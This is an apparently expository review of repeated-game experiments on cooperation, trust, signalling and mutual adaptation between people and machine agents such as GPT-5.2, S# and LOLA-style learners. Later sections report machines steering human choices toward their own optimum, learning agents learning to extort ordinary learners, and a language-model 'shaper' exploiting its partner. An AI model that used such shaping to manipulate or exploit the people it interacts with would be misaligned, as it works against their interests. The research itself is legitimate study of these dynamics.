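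Suppose a person has to choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks their partner is equally likely to play either. The higher threshold is the continuation probability above which grim trigger, which opens with cooperation, earns more on average. With the standard payoffs, this threshold is 0.6. At that probability, grim trigger earns 7.5 against itself and 1.5 against a defector, while always defecting earns 6.5 and 2.5, so both strategies average 4.5.

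The table shows how often people opened with cooperation after their first three supergames, which the researchers left out as practice.

| Continuation probability | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimiser | The optimiser itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% | 100% |

People cooperated less with the imitator than with a person at every continuation probability. This is the best evidence here about trust in machines, because the two behaved alike and mainly the label differed. But the program's earnings went to nobody, which may have made people less generous, as in the dictator game.

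The threshold implies that nobody should open with cooperation below 0.583 and everybody should above it. People did open with cooperation more often above it, but the increase was smaller than predicted. With human partners, the rate rose by only 29 percentage points, and nearly half of opening moves below the threshold were cooperative. With the optimiser, the rate rose by 48 points.

The optimiser matched the prediction exactly, although nobody had given it the formula. But Blonski and colleagues used only one payoff table and one continuation probability above the threshold, so any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would have fitted equally well. The optimiser's own switch from defection to cooperation also explains much of why people's behaviour changed more sharply against it, because they could have been responding to that switch.

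At a continuation probability of 0.85, people played a program that always opened with cooperation, yet 43% of their own opening moves were defections. They averaged 87 points a round, compared with 56 for the program and 70 for people who played each other. For the gap between people and the program to be that large, people must have defected while the program cooperated in roughly a quarter of rounds or more. They took advantage of the program's cooperation, much as people had done in the Trust game.

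Anwar and Georgalos found similar caution among the 54 people who played GPT-5.2 without being able to talk to it. The model cooperated in the first round at least 98% of the time, but people did so only 50% to 65% of the time, depending on the supergame. The continuation probability was 0.8, above the threshold of about 0.65 for these payoffs. Cooperation broke down in 64% of supergames, and the person defected first in nearly all of these.

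The model then usually defected until the supergame ended. This doesn't necessarily mean it was unforgiving, since a tit-for-tat player also keeps defecting for as long as its partner does. A person could probably have restored cooperation by cooperating once while the model defected. With those payoffs, the person would have lost 17 points in that round and gained 13 in each later round of mutual cooperation, so they would have needed two such rounds to come out ahead. Supergames lasted only five rounds on average, which left little time to recover the loss if cooperation broke down late. People's willingness to try also changes with their experience of earlier partners.

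### Forgiving a partner that withdraws its trust

Brief advice can make people more forgiving. In *(Re)building Cooperation*, Guennouni, Dupret and colleagues (2026) had 318 people play two 15-round trust games with computer investors. In each round, the investor sent some of its 20 units, the game tripled the amount sent, and the participant chose how much to send back. The investor switched between low, medium and high trust according to what it had gained or lost in the previous round. The researchers had fitted this rule to data from human investors, and it never changed during the games.

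Late in each game, the investor sent only 2 units, whatever the participant had done. Between the two games, half the participants read a short text explaining that punishment could make the other player trust them even less and suggesting that they respond kindly. The rest solved anagrams.

In the second game, people who had read the advice returned 47% of what they received, compared with 41% in the other group. The gap widened to 13 percentage points when the investor sent only 2 units. About 20% of the advised group retaliated, compared with 37% of the others. Retaliating meant returning less than 30% on average from that round on. The program that played the investor responded to this forgiveness by sending the advised group more. The advice worked about equally well whether participants thought they were playing a person or a computer.

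The same people then played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat program that defected without provocation in round four. The advice made no detectable difference. Seven rounds may have been too few to show one, but forgiveness also differs between the two games. Participants in the trust game saw the investor's move before they responded, whereas forgiving a defection in the prisoner's dilemma means cooperating without knowing whether the partner is about to defect again.

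### When people think the machine is learning

In most of these experiments, people had little reason to think that their behaviour would change the machine. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who did have such a reason. Thirty participants each played 50 rounds with each of three partners, described as a person, a rule-based AI and a language model. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. All three partners were really GPT-4 Turbo. Its weights stayed fixed, but the researchers gave it the participant's choice after every round, so it could adapt during the game.

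Some participants said they played carefully with the language model because it might learn from them. One did not want to defect lightly, in case the model labelled them as a betrayer and cooperation became hard to restore. Another wanted to make a good impression and "cultivate a cooperative LLM agent". A third thought the model might learn their behaviour and become their "shadow". By contrast, participants described defecting early against the supposed rule-based program to see how it would respond.

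This belief favours trust in the opening rounds, because it makes an early defection seem damaging. How damaging it is depends on the machine's memory. Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round, and a Q-learner with a high learning rate soon overwrites the effect of an early defection. Blonski and colleagues' optimiser, however, took the first round's moves into account throughout the supergame, and a language model can have the whole record in its prompt. Participants who worried about first impressions therefore had good reason to with this kind of machine.

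The belief may also make people less forgiving later. Participants described a defection by the language model as a sign that it had learned bad behaviour, and some were angry. They dismissed the same move by the supposed rule-based program as fixed code. When asked which they would condemn more for a betrayal, 83% chose the language model. Jiang and colleagues report that people cooperated more with the language model than with the rule-based program early on, but that cooperation fell sharply after about round 15.

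Over all 50 rounds, people cooperated about 48% of the time with each supposed AI and 54% with the supposed person. The study's closest measure of trust is how often people cooperated without a cooperative move from the partner, and the label had no significant overall effect on it. The researchers also report more forgiveness toward the supposed person than toward the language model. But their measure counts the partner's cooperative moves before mutual cooperation resumes, so a high score could also mean that people were slow to return the partner's cooperation.

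The interviews took place after the games, and the study did not vary the belief about learning separately from the label. Participants who thought the machine was learning might have cooperated early for other reasons, such as finding a language model more personable. If the belief has an effect, it seems to encourage trust at the start and resentment after a defection. Someone trying to teach a machine that explores at random would need to forgive some defections, since not all of them reflect what it has learned.

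## Signalling: messages and patterns of moves

When a person cooperates after a defection, a learning agent can't tell whether the person is forgiving one mistake or will put up with any number of them. The person could say which. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, it binds nobody, and the other side can't verify it. It isn't obvious why cheap talk should change anything, because a player who plans to defect can promise cooperation as easily as one who means it.

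### Why a free message can matter

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, cheap talk should not matter to players who care only about their own payoffs, because defection earns more whatever the other player has promised.

A repeated game can have several stable arrangements, and a player's best choice depends on which one they expect. At the threshold of 0.6 for the standard payoffs, for example, a person who thinks their partner is 40% likely to play grim trigger should defect. If the partner's message promising to cooperate raises that estimate to 60%, they should cooperate. The partner then has a reason to keep the promise, because cooperating with a grim-trigger player earns more than defecting.

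A message can also explain a punishment. A learner that remembers only one round can't work out from the moves when a two-round punishment will end, but it would learn this from the message "One more round, then I'll cooperate." The people who used rewards as messages to a virtual dog had no way to state such a plan.

A learning agent can use a message only if its program has an input for it. Adding a choice of two messages to the state of a Q-learner with one round of memory would double its table from eight entries to sixteen. The learner would have to learn the value of "I'll cooperate" from the payoffs that followed it. Even then, knowing the person's next move would not by itself make the learner cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The useful message is about how the person will respond to the learner's moves. A language model has learned what such sentences mean before the game starts,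 but the programmers of a simpler agent have to build in a translation.

### Signalling through moves

A person can also signal through a recognisable pattern of moves, such as swerving and driving on in alternate rounds of the game of chicken to propose taking turns. Whether a program can respond to the pattern depends on its memory.

A Q-learner with no memory can learn only that the person swerves half the time. If its own moves bear no relation to the pattern, swerving earns it 3 or 1 and driving on earns it 4 or 0. Both average 2, so it has no reason to prefer either move. A best-response program reacts to the person's previous move, so it is always one round late and ends up making the same move as the person. Both swerve in one round and drive on in the next, earning 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5 each.

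A Q-learner that remembers the last round can do better. Over many rounds, it can learn to drive on after the person drives on and to swerve after the person swerves. Each player then averages 2.5. The learner can't recognise the proposal from the first two moves, and longer patterns generally require more memory.

Unlike messages, moves affect payoffs. Taking turns in this version of chicken earns each player 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from mutual swerving, so it makes sense only if the players can't achieve mutual swerving. In other games, taking turns is the best arrangement available. One example is the Alternator Game, used in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), in which each player has three moves. Players who take turns earning 100 and 40 average 70 each, while the best equal split in a single round gives them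 only 40 each.

### How S++ chooses a strategy

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues built a learning agent that can send messages and act on those it receives. It extends an earlier algorithm, S++, which learns during play by choosing among ready-made strategies called experts.

Before the first round, S++ uses the payoff table to work out which arrangements the two players might settle on. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, these include mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3 each, one-sided arrangements that give one player 5 and the other 0, and alternations between two of these. The algorithm leaves out longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to follow. It selects five arrangements and builds two experts for each. One expert only plays its own part, while the other also punishes a partner who departs from the arrangement, until the partner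 has lost more than it gained. Punishing a defection from mutual cooperation takes two rounds if the partner keeps defecting. The version that played against people had three more experts, including a small learning program and a strategy that secures the best guaranteed payoff.

S++ then repeats four steps.

1. It estimates the highest payoff that each expert could bring and discards those below its aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable.
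2. It picks one of the remaining experts by a rule that looks for a good enough payoff instead of the best one.
3. It follows that expert for m rounds.
4. It updates its aspiration level α using the average payoff R from those rounds and a learning rate λ between 0 and 1:

α ← λᵐ × α + (1 − λᵐ) × R

Suppose the aspiration level is 4, λ is 0.9, and S++ averages 1 point over three rounds because the person refuses to be exploited. The new level is 0.729 × 4 + 0.271 × 1, or about 3.19. Three more rounds like these bring it down to 2.59, so mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points, is now good enough.

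A person can therefore force S++ to lower its demands by holding out, and can even push it into accepting less than a fair share. In simulated games of chicken, S++ first tried to get the larger share from a copy of itself and switched to fair strategies when that failed. Against a program that insisted on the larger share, it learned to give way.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and only S++ was among the best on all six measures at every length. It was less successful with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and its human partner both cooperated in less than 30% of rounds, though pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

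### What S# adds

The new algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), chooses experts in the same way but can also exchange messages with the other player. At the start of each round, both players can send messages from a fixed list, and neither sees the other's before sending their own.

The messages S# sends depend on the expert it is following and on what has just happened. When that expert is one that punishes, S# starts by proposing an arrangement and threatening to punish any departure from it. It then sends praise if the partner complies and a complaint if the partner doesn't. If the partner has gained by defecting, S# announces the punishment, and when the punishment is over it sends a message of forgiveness. S# usually does what it proposes because its messages come from the strategy it is about to follow.

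S# also uses the partner's latest proposal to narrow its choice of experts. It considers only those that fit the proposal and meet its aspiration level. If there are none, it ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would. In the example above, S# would have ignored a person's proposal of mutual cooperation when its aspiration level was 3.19. At 2.59, the same proposal would have led it directly to an expert that cooperates, saving it some searching.

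S# limits the damage from a dishonest partner in two ways. It takes a partner's proposals into account less often if the partner breaks them, and it stops sending messages if the partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals.

### S# and people

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 participants, who played 472 repeated games in all. In the last study, 66 people played chicken, the Alternator Game and a prisoner's dilemma with S# or with each other, without knowing which. Only some pairs could send messages. Without messages, S# is identical to S++.

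Without messages, people did not often cooperate with each other or with S#. With messages, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair. Mutual cooperation here means the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the Alternator Game, that means taking turns.

S# sent more threats and expressions of hatred than people did, and less praise. Participants nevertheless rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and many could not tell whether they were playing S# or a person.

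Messages helped pairs reach cooperation sooner, but many people abandoned it even after two rounds of cooperating, which almost always lowered their own payoffs. S# rarely did this. A sizable share of people also broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had stuck with cooperation and kept their promises as reliably as S#, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# programs, which cooperated the most. This estimate assumes that people would otherwise have played the same way.

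The doubling shows that talk helps a person and a learning agent cooperate. But S# gained the ability to speak and the ability to listen at the same time, so we can't tell whether the talk changed the person's behaviour, the agent's, or both.

### What the machine says

Oudah and colleagues varied how the machine communicated. They had 96 people play four games of 50 rounds each, half with S# and half with EEE#, another learning agent that can send and receive messages. EEE# usually follows the expert with the best estimated payoff. It sometimes tries others at random, but does so less often as the game goes on. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a program.

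Each participant met four personas, one per game. Carnegie was polite and appreciative, Spock stated facts without emotion, and Biff was insulting. After punishing the participant, Carnegie might apologise, Spock might say "I punished u" and Biff might say "in your face". The fourth persona, Thumper, said nothing but still took the participant's proposals into account.

People cooperated less with Thumper than with any of the others, including Biff. Carnegie and Spock got similar results, so Carnegie's warmth had no noticeable benefit over Spock's plain statements of fact. People thought less of Biff's character than of Carnegie's or Spock's, though, because Biff was rude.

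This is the best evidence here that a person's proposals are not enough to secure cooperation. Thumper could act on a proposal but had no way to signal acceptance. A person who saw no reply might have concluded that nobody was listening and gone back to defending themselves.

The machine's moves also mattered. When a person exploited it, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time and EEE# only 27% of the time. People earned more with EEE#, but they cooperated more with S# when it used the Carnegie or Spock persona. Polite messages gave people less reason to cooperate when the partner seldom punished exploitation.

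In a second study, 48 people played the same games with the Carnegie version of S# and with three limited versions that could neither understand proposals nor state plans. The Carnegie version did better on every measure, including people's cooperation and their opinion of their partner. Among the limited versions, the one that made friendly remarks did not do detectably better than the one that stayed silent, which fits the idea that messages work by picking out an arrangement. But all three limited versions lacked both abilities, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

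### Talking to a language model

Participants in these studies chose their proposals from a short list. Anwar and Georgalos instead let people chat freely with GPT-5.2, whose weights stayed fixed. One group chatted for up to three minutes before each supergame, and another for up to two minutes before every round. A third group could not chat with the model, and a fourth chatted with another person before every round.

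| Partner and chat | Participants | Both cooperated | Participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 45.3% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 81.2% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 83.2% | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 69.0% | 76% |

The increase in first-round cooperation came entirely from people, who cooperated in 50–65% of first rounds without chat and 85–93% with chat before every round. The model cooperated in the first round of about nine out of ten supergames or more, with or without chat, so messages could do little to raise its rate. In later rounds the model mostly copied its partner, so it also cooperated more when people did.

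With these payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.8, a person needs to think their partner is only about 27% likely to play grim trigger for cooperation to be the better choice. Without chat, many people apparently thought the chance was lower than that, and they had to learn by playing what they could have learned in advance through chat. Experience partly made up for the lack of chat, since mutual cooperation without it rose from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three.

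The content of the chats also suggests that the model was doing most of the teaching.

| Share of each speaker's contributions containing | Model, before first round | People, before first round | Model, every round | People, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for the repeated game | 98% | 21% | 80% | 3% |
| A promise or commitment | 98% | 39% | 99% | 27% |
| A threat to punish | 96% | 11% | 64% | 2% |

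Anwar and Georgalos report that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. These figures combine people and the model they played with, GPT-5.2. In the group that chatted every round, a player had threatened punishment in 108 cases where the partner had just defected, and followed through in half of them. People made only about 14 of the 558 threats in that group, so the model made at least 94 of the 108. It also made nearly all the statements of conditional cooperation. The result therefore describes GPT-5.2 much better than it describes people.

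Chatting before every round raised cooperation hardly more than a single chat did. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, with the same payoffs but noise in the moves players observed, repeated chat raised cooperation between people by about 11 percentage points more than a single chat did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation, and that little repair is needed with a partner that opens cooperatively and rarely defects first.

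The comparison between partners is less certain than the effect of chat. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. The 14-point gap in mutual cooperation is larger partly because the model cooperated reliably. The two groups that chatted with the model were also at a different university from the other two. Being at different universities probably wouldn't be enough to produce a 35-point gap between similar groups of students, but it could more plausibly produce one of 8 points.

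### When an agreement isn't enough

People who agree to cooperate with a machine don't always do so. For *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with people or with GPT-4 agents. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. Each player sent their partner two messages before every round. The main results come from groups that knew what kind of partner they had.

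The agents differed only in their instructions. Selfish agents pursued their own payoff and cooperative agents pursued the pair's total. Fair agents balanced the two, with slightly more weight on their own payoff. People often agreed to cooperate with all three kinds, and they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with human partners. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and with the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents always cooperated and kept their promises.

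Fair agents occasionally broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few. This does not show that breaking promises encourages cooperation, because the analysis combined all three kinds of agent. The result may only reflect the difference between fair agents and cooperative ones, which broke no promises. The researchers describe their findings as correlations. People who played fair agents also expected other participants to cooperate more, and this expectation was the strongest predictor of their own cooperation.

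Participants knew they would face a new partner in every round, so nobody could teach a partner and benefit from it later. The experiment shows that what a machine does with an agreement affects whether people honour it, but it provides little evidence about repeated play with one machine. In a repeated game, a person also has to consider how the same partner will respond next time, which gives promises and threats a force they lacked here.

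### Whether the person's message changes the machine

The design of EEE# shows exactly how a message can change a learner. When a person proposes an arrangement, EEE# revises its estimate of every expert that fits the proposal:

new estimate = w × value of the proposal + (1 − w) × estimate from experience

The weight w is 1/(1 + n/9), where n is the number of rounds for which EEE# has followed that expert, so a person's proposal counts for less as EEE# gains experience with the expert. In the prisoner's dilemma that Oudah and colleagues used, the payoff was 60 for mutual cooperation and 20 for mutual defection. If the person proposes cooperation and EEE# has never tried a matching expert, it estimates that expert's value at 60. If it has followed the expert for nine rounds and its estimate from experience is 20, the weight is one half and the new estimate is 40.

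So a person's message can change what these programs do next. This may not account for the extra cooperation in the experiments, because the programs' own messages also affect what the person does.

Crandall and colleagues tested an early version, S#-, that sent messages but ignored the ones it received. People played it in the Block Game, in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), an equal split earns each player 18 points per round, while taking turns getting the best set earns each player 40 and 10 in alternate rounds, an average of 25. S#- earned substantially more with people when it could send messages, and the messages people sent can't explain this because the program ignored them.

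| Program | States its plans | Acts on the person's proposals | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| S# | Yes | Yes | Twice as much mutual cooperation as without messages |
| S#- | Yes | No | Higher payoffs than without messages |
| S# or EEE# as Thumper | No | Yes | Less cooperation from people than with any persona that spoke |
| S# with friendly remarks but no plans | No | No | No detectable improvement over silence |

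The rows come from different studies and games, so they can't be read as a single experiment. Still, the machine's statements helped even when it ignored the person's messages, while listening without speaking gave the worst results of any persona in its study. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the machine's influence on people. Listening may still help, since both speaking and responding to messages improved cooperation in simulations where copies of S# played each other.

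The evidence from GPT-5.2 is also weak on this point. The conversation was part of its prompt, so a person's words could have affected its later moves. After a single chat, the estimated share of the model's play that fitted grim trigger was 43%, compared with 8% without chat. But Anwar and Georgalos attribute such differences to the moves the model faced rather than to a change in its strategy. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat also produce the same moves when both players cooperate throughout, which makes the estimates hard to interpret.

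To test whether people can teach an agent by talking to it, researchers would need to have people send messages to two versions of the agent that speak the same way, only one of which uses the messages it receives. None of these studies made that comparison with people.

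## When the person and the machine are both adapting

In the experiments with S#, the machine's messages seem to have changed people more than people's messages changed the machine. A machine can also influence a person through its moves alone, because the person is learning which moves bring good results. When both sides adapt, the result depends largely on which one adjusts to the other.

### Who leads and who follows

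In the game below, the person chooses up or down and the machine chooses left or right. The person's payoff comes first.

| | Machine plays left | Machine plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Person plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Person plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Playing up earns the person 1 point more than playing down, whatever the machine does, and the machine's best reply to up is left. Up and left is therefore the Nash equilibrium. But if the person keeps playing down, a machine that adapts will switch to right, and the person gets 3 instead of 2. This is the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader, because the person takes the machine's reply into account instead of treating its move as fixed.

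How quickly the machine adapts matters because people learn from results. Against a best-response program, a person who plays down loses 1 point in the first round and gains 1 point in every later round. If the machine takes 50 rounds to change its move, a person who tries down for five rounds loses points in every one and goes back to up.

### A machine that steered people

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied people and machines that adapted to each other. Each participant moved a cursor to choose a number h between −1 and 1, while the machine chose a number m that the participant could not see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's current penalty, and participants were told to keep the bar as small as possible. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, and everyone received a fixed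 $2. Chasnov and colleagues published the work in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

The two costs were:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

For any h, the machine does best by choosing m = h. If m stays fixed, the person does best by choosing h = m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only when h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. But if the machine copies the person immediately, the person in effect chooses both numbers and does best by choosing 0.2.

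In the first experiment, the machine closed a fraction α of the gap between m and h at each update. The researchers tested seven values of α, from 0, which kept m at −0.2, to 1, which made the machine copy the person at once. As α rose, people's typical choices moved from the Nash equilibrium to the outcome in which the person leads. At both extremes the machine followed a fixed rule, so only the values in between show what happens when it adapts gradually.

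People could lead because they responded to everything that changed the bar, including the machine's reaction. If they had responded only to the direct effect of their own number, as a simple learning program does, the pair would have settled at the Nash equilibrium at any speed.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people's choices changed when it shifted its own number, then picked the best rule given that estimate. It repeated this ten times. People adapted to each new rule, and the changes favoured them at the machine's expense, so a more accurate model of the person was not enough to give the machine the lead.

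The third machine succeeded with a simpler method. It used rules of the form m = L × h and tried two slightly different values of L in each pair of 20-second trials, then moved L toward the value that gave it the lower cost. Over ten updates, people's choices shifted from the outcome they would pick as leaders to the machine's optimum, where both numbers are 0. By the end, the machine's costs were not detectably higher than the lowest possible.

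This follows from the person's cost function. Near 0, raising h increases the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, while raising m lowers it at a rate of 22/75. If m rises by L for each unit increase in h, the two effects cancel when L is 5/11. A person facing that rule sees the bar grow whichever way they move from 0, so they stay there. The machine reached a rule close to this one without estimating the person's costs.

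| Outcome | Machine's rule | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | m = −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | m = h | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly predicts the other's responses | m = 1.35h | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | m = (5/11)h | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

These are theoretical values, calculated from the two cost functions. If the machine had led by holding a single number, it could have lowered its cost only to 0.016. It did better by committing to a rule for responding to the person, which game theorists call reverse Stackelberg leadership.

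The machine could steer people because they responded to its rule about as well as they could. They ended up worse off than if they had led, but better off than at the Nash equilibrium. At the machine's optimum, only the person is tempted to move away, so the game is not quite a social dilemma. The costs were only numbers on a screen, and people might have resisted more if they had been losing money to the machine.

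### How the display changes who leads

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first of these experiments with more complex games and two kinds of display. In the main version, the person and the machine each controlled two numbers. One group of 30 people saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed the cost of nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was.

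With the circle, a slow machine again produced results near the Nash equilibrium, and a fast one let the person lead. The machine's cost was lowest at a middle speed, where play passed close to the machine's optimum. A designer could therefore favour the machine just by choosing how fast it adapts, although this depends on where its optimum lies.

The grid gave people more information but moved their choices toward the Nash equilibrium. Isa and colleagues suggest that people followed the lighter dots, which marked lower costs. Following the dots works well against a machine that doesn't change its action, but a leader also needs to account for the machine's reaction, which the dots don't show.

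The display's effect may be smaller than it looks. The researchers recorded 60 samples a second with the circle but only 24 with the grid, and their published procedure updates the machine once per sample. If the experiment followed that procedure, a machine with a rate of 0.01 needed about 1.2 seconds to close half the gap to its best reply with the circle and 2.9 seconds with the grid. A slower machine would have moved play toward the Nash equilibrium even with the same display.

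### Opponent shaping and LOLA

An early method of opponent shaping, or choosing moves for their effect on another agent's learning, was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its strategy in the direction that would raise its payoff if its partner's strategy stayed the same. LOLA adds a term for the partner's next learning step. If x and y are single numbers describing the agent's and the partner's strategies, and V₁ and V₂ are their payoffs, the simplest version is:

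change in x ∝ ∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y

The ordinary learner uses only ∂V₁/∂x. In the extra term, η is the partner's learning rate and ∂V₁/∂y is how much the agent gains from a change in the partner's strategy. The last factor is how much a change in x alters the direction in which the partner learns.

Suppose the partner cooperates at random with probability y. The agent cooperates with probability x after the partner cooperates, and never after the partner defects. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the partner gains from cooperating more often only if x(4 − 2y) is above 1. If x is 0.2 and y is 0.1, the expression equals 0.76, so the partner is learning to defect.

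An ordinary learner in the agent's place would also cooperate less, because returning cooperation lowers its immediate payoff (∂V₁/∂x is −0.11). For a LOLA agent, the extra term outweighs this loss. With η at 0.1, ∂V₁/∂y at 3.76 and the last factor at 3.8, the term is about +1.43. The agent therefore returns cooperation more often, and once x passes 0.26, the partner starts learning to cooperate.

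Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat by playing each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses: it assumes that the agent knows how its partner learns, its estimates are noisy, and it considers only the immediate effect on the partner's learning.

### When agents that shape each other cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that doesn't require knowing the partner's learning rule. The agent plays a series of games with a partner that learns after each one, but the agent updates its own strategy only after the whole series. It can then credit a move with rewards that came in later games because the partner had learned from that move.

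The difficult part is weighing those later rewards correctly. The partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, so a single move has a small effect on its next update, but that update changes its play in all B games. The method therefore divides the reward from the rest of the current game by B and adds the average reward per game from all later games. An earlier method gave the current game too much weight, and agents trained with it in the same tests ended up defecting.

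The researchers also used a simple prisoner's dilemma to explain when such agents cooperate. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners, even if the agents had started by always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion played each other, both began to cooperate, because each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more.

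A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In a group that also included ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents learned by playing them that their own moves could change a partner's behaviour, so they shifted from defection toward extortion. Playing other learning-aware agents then moved them from extortion to cooperation.

This also explains why LOLA sometimes fails. If a LOLA agent predicts only a few of its partner's learning steps, the predicted partner remains similar to the real one, which is also trying to extort, and the two agents cooperate. If it predicts many steps, the predicted partner has already given in to extortion, so both agents keep trying to extort and earn little.

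These simulations, which involved no people, suggest that a learning-aware agent has a reason to extort somebody who always adapts to whatever brings the most reward, and to cooperate with somebody who resists extortion and rewards cooperation. Being shaped can still benefit the learner. In another simulated game, where players collected apples and could clean a river to make more grow, ordinary learners did more of the cleaning than the agent that shaped them, but they got more reward than they did with agents trained by other methods.

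### Language models that shape their partners

Segura and colleagues tested opponent shaping with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Both copies' weights were updated during training, whereas the language models that people played in earlier experiments had fixed weights. The ordinary learner updated after each 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games in a row and saw a running tally of the outcomes across those games.

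In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned 0. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
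| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost all the time while its partner kept cooperating. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Giving an ordinary learner a tally of the current game did not produce the same result, so the extra information alone does not explain it.

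The partner could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting, so it had not learned the best response to the shaper. It may have almost stopped trying defection by the time cooperation was no longer worthwhile. This result is very different from Chasnov and colleagues', where people responded well and the machine still achieved its objective. All the partners here were machines, and a person who kept getting 0 would probably start defecting long before the end.

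The last two rows show that the same method can produce cooperation. In the stag hunt, the shaper moved its partner out of a poor equilibrium and both gained. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the partner's payoffs stayed the same, but the shaper's were changed to favor mutual cooperation, and it taught its partner to cooperate. The partner's outcome therefore depends heavily on what the shaper's designers reward.

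### People and fast learners in the same game

Early experiments with people used programs that could adapt within about 50 rounds. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues had 58 people play a prisoner's dilemma, chicken and two games with three moves per player. Each participant played each game with a different partner, without knowing whether that partner was a person or a program.

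Two of the programs, S++ (the algorithm behind S#) and a model-based reinforcement learner, learned during play. The model-based learner estimated how its partner would move after each outcome and calculated the best response. S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with each other, but the model-based learner earned less. The researchers compared payoffs, not how often each pair cooperated. People often failed to reach mutually beneficial compromises with each other, so matching their payoffs was not a high standard.

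In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (2015), Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues counted how many pairs had reached cooperation by the end of 50 rounds. Their prisoner's dilemma was a maze in which two players had to pass through gates to reach opposite corners. If both chose the cooperative gate, each earned 16 points. If both tried the shortest route, each earned 7. If only one took the shortest route, that player earned 22 and the other 0.

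The researchers ran two studies with 48 people each. In the first, participants could not communicate and did not know who their partner was. One of the programs they could be paired with was mega-S++, a version of S++ for games with several moves per round. Another used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for games such as poker. In the second study, people either talked to each other or heard mega-S++ speak through a small robot.

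| Person's partner | Pairs | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, silent | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| mega-S++, silent | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Poker-style program, silent | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Another person, talking | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| mega-S++, commenting on past moves | 12 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| mega-S++, also stating its plans | 12 | 9.5 | 2 |

The halves appear to be pairs that the researchers split between two outcomes. Without communication, mega-S++ did slightly better with people than people did with each other, but twelve pairs are too few to show a real difference. Even after play settled into mutual defection, mega-S++ tried the cooperative gate every few rounds, and the person could have responded by cooperating too.

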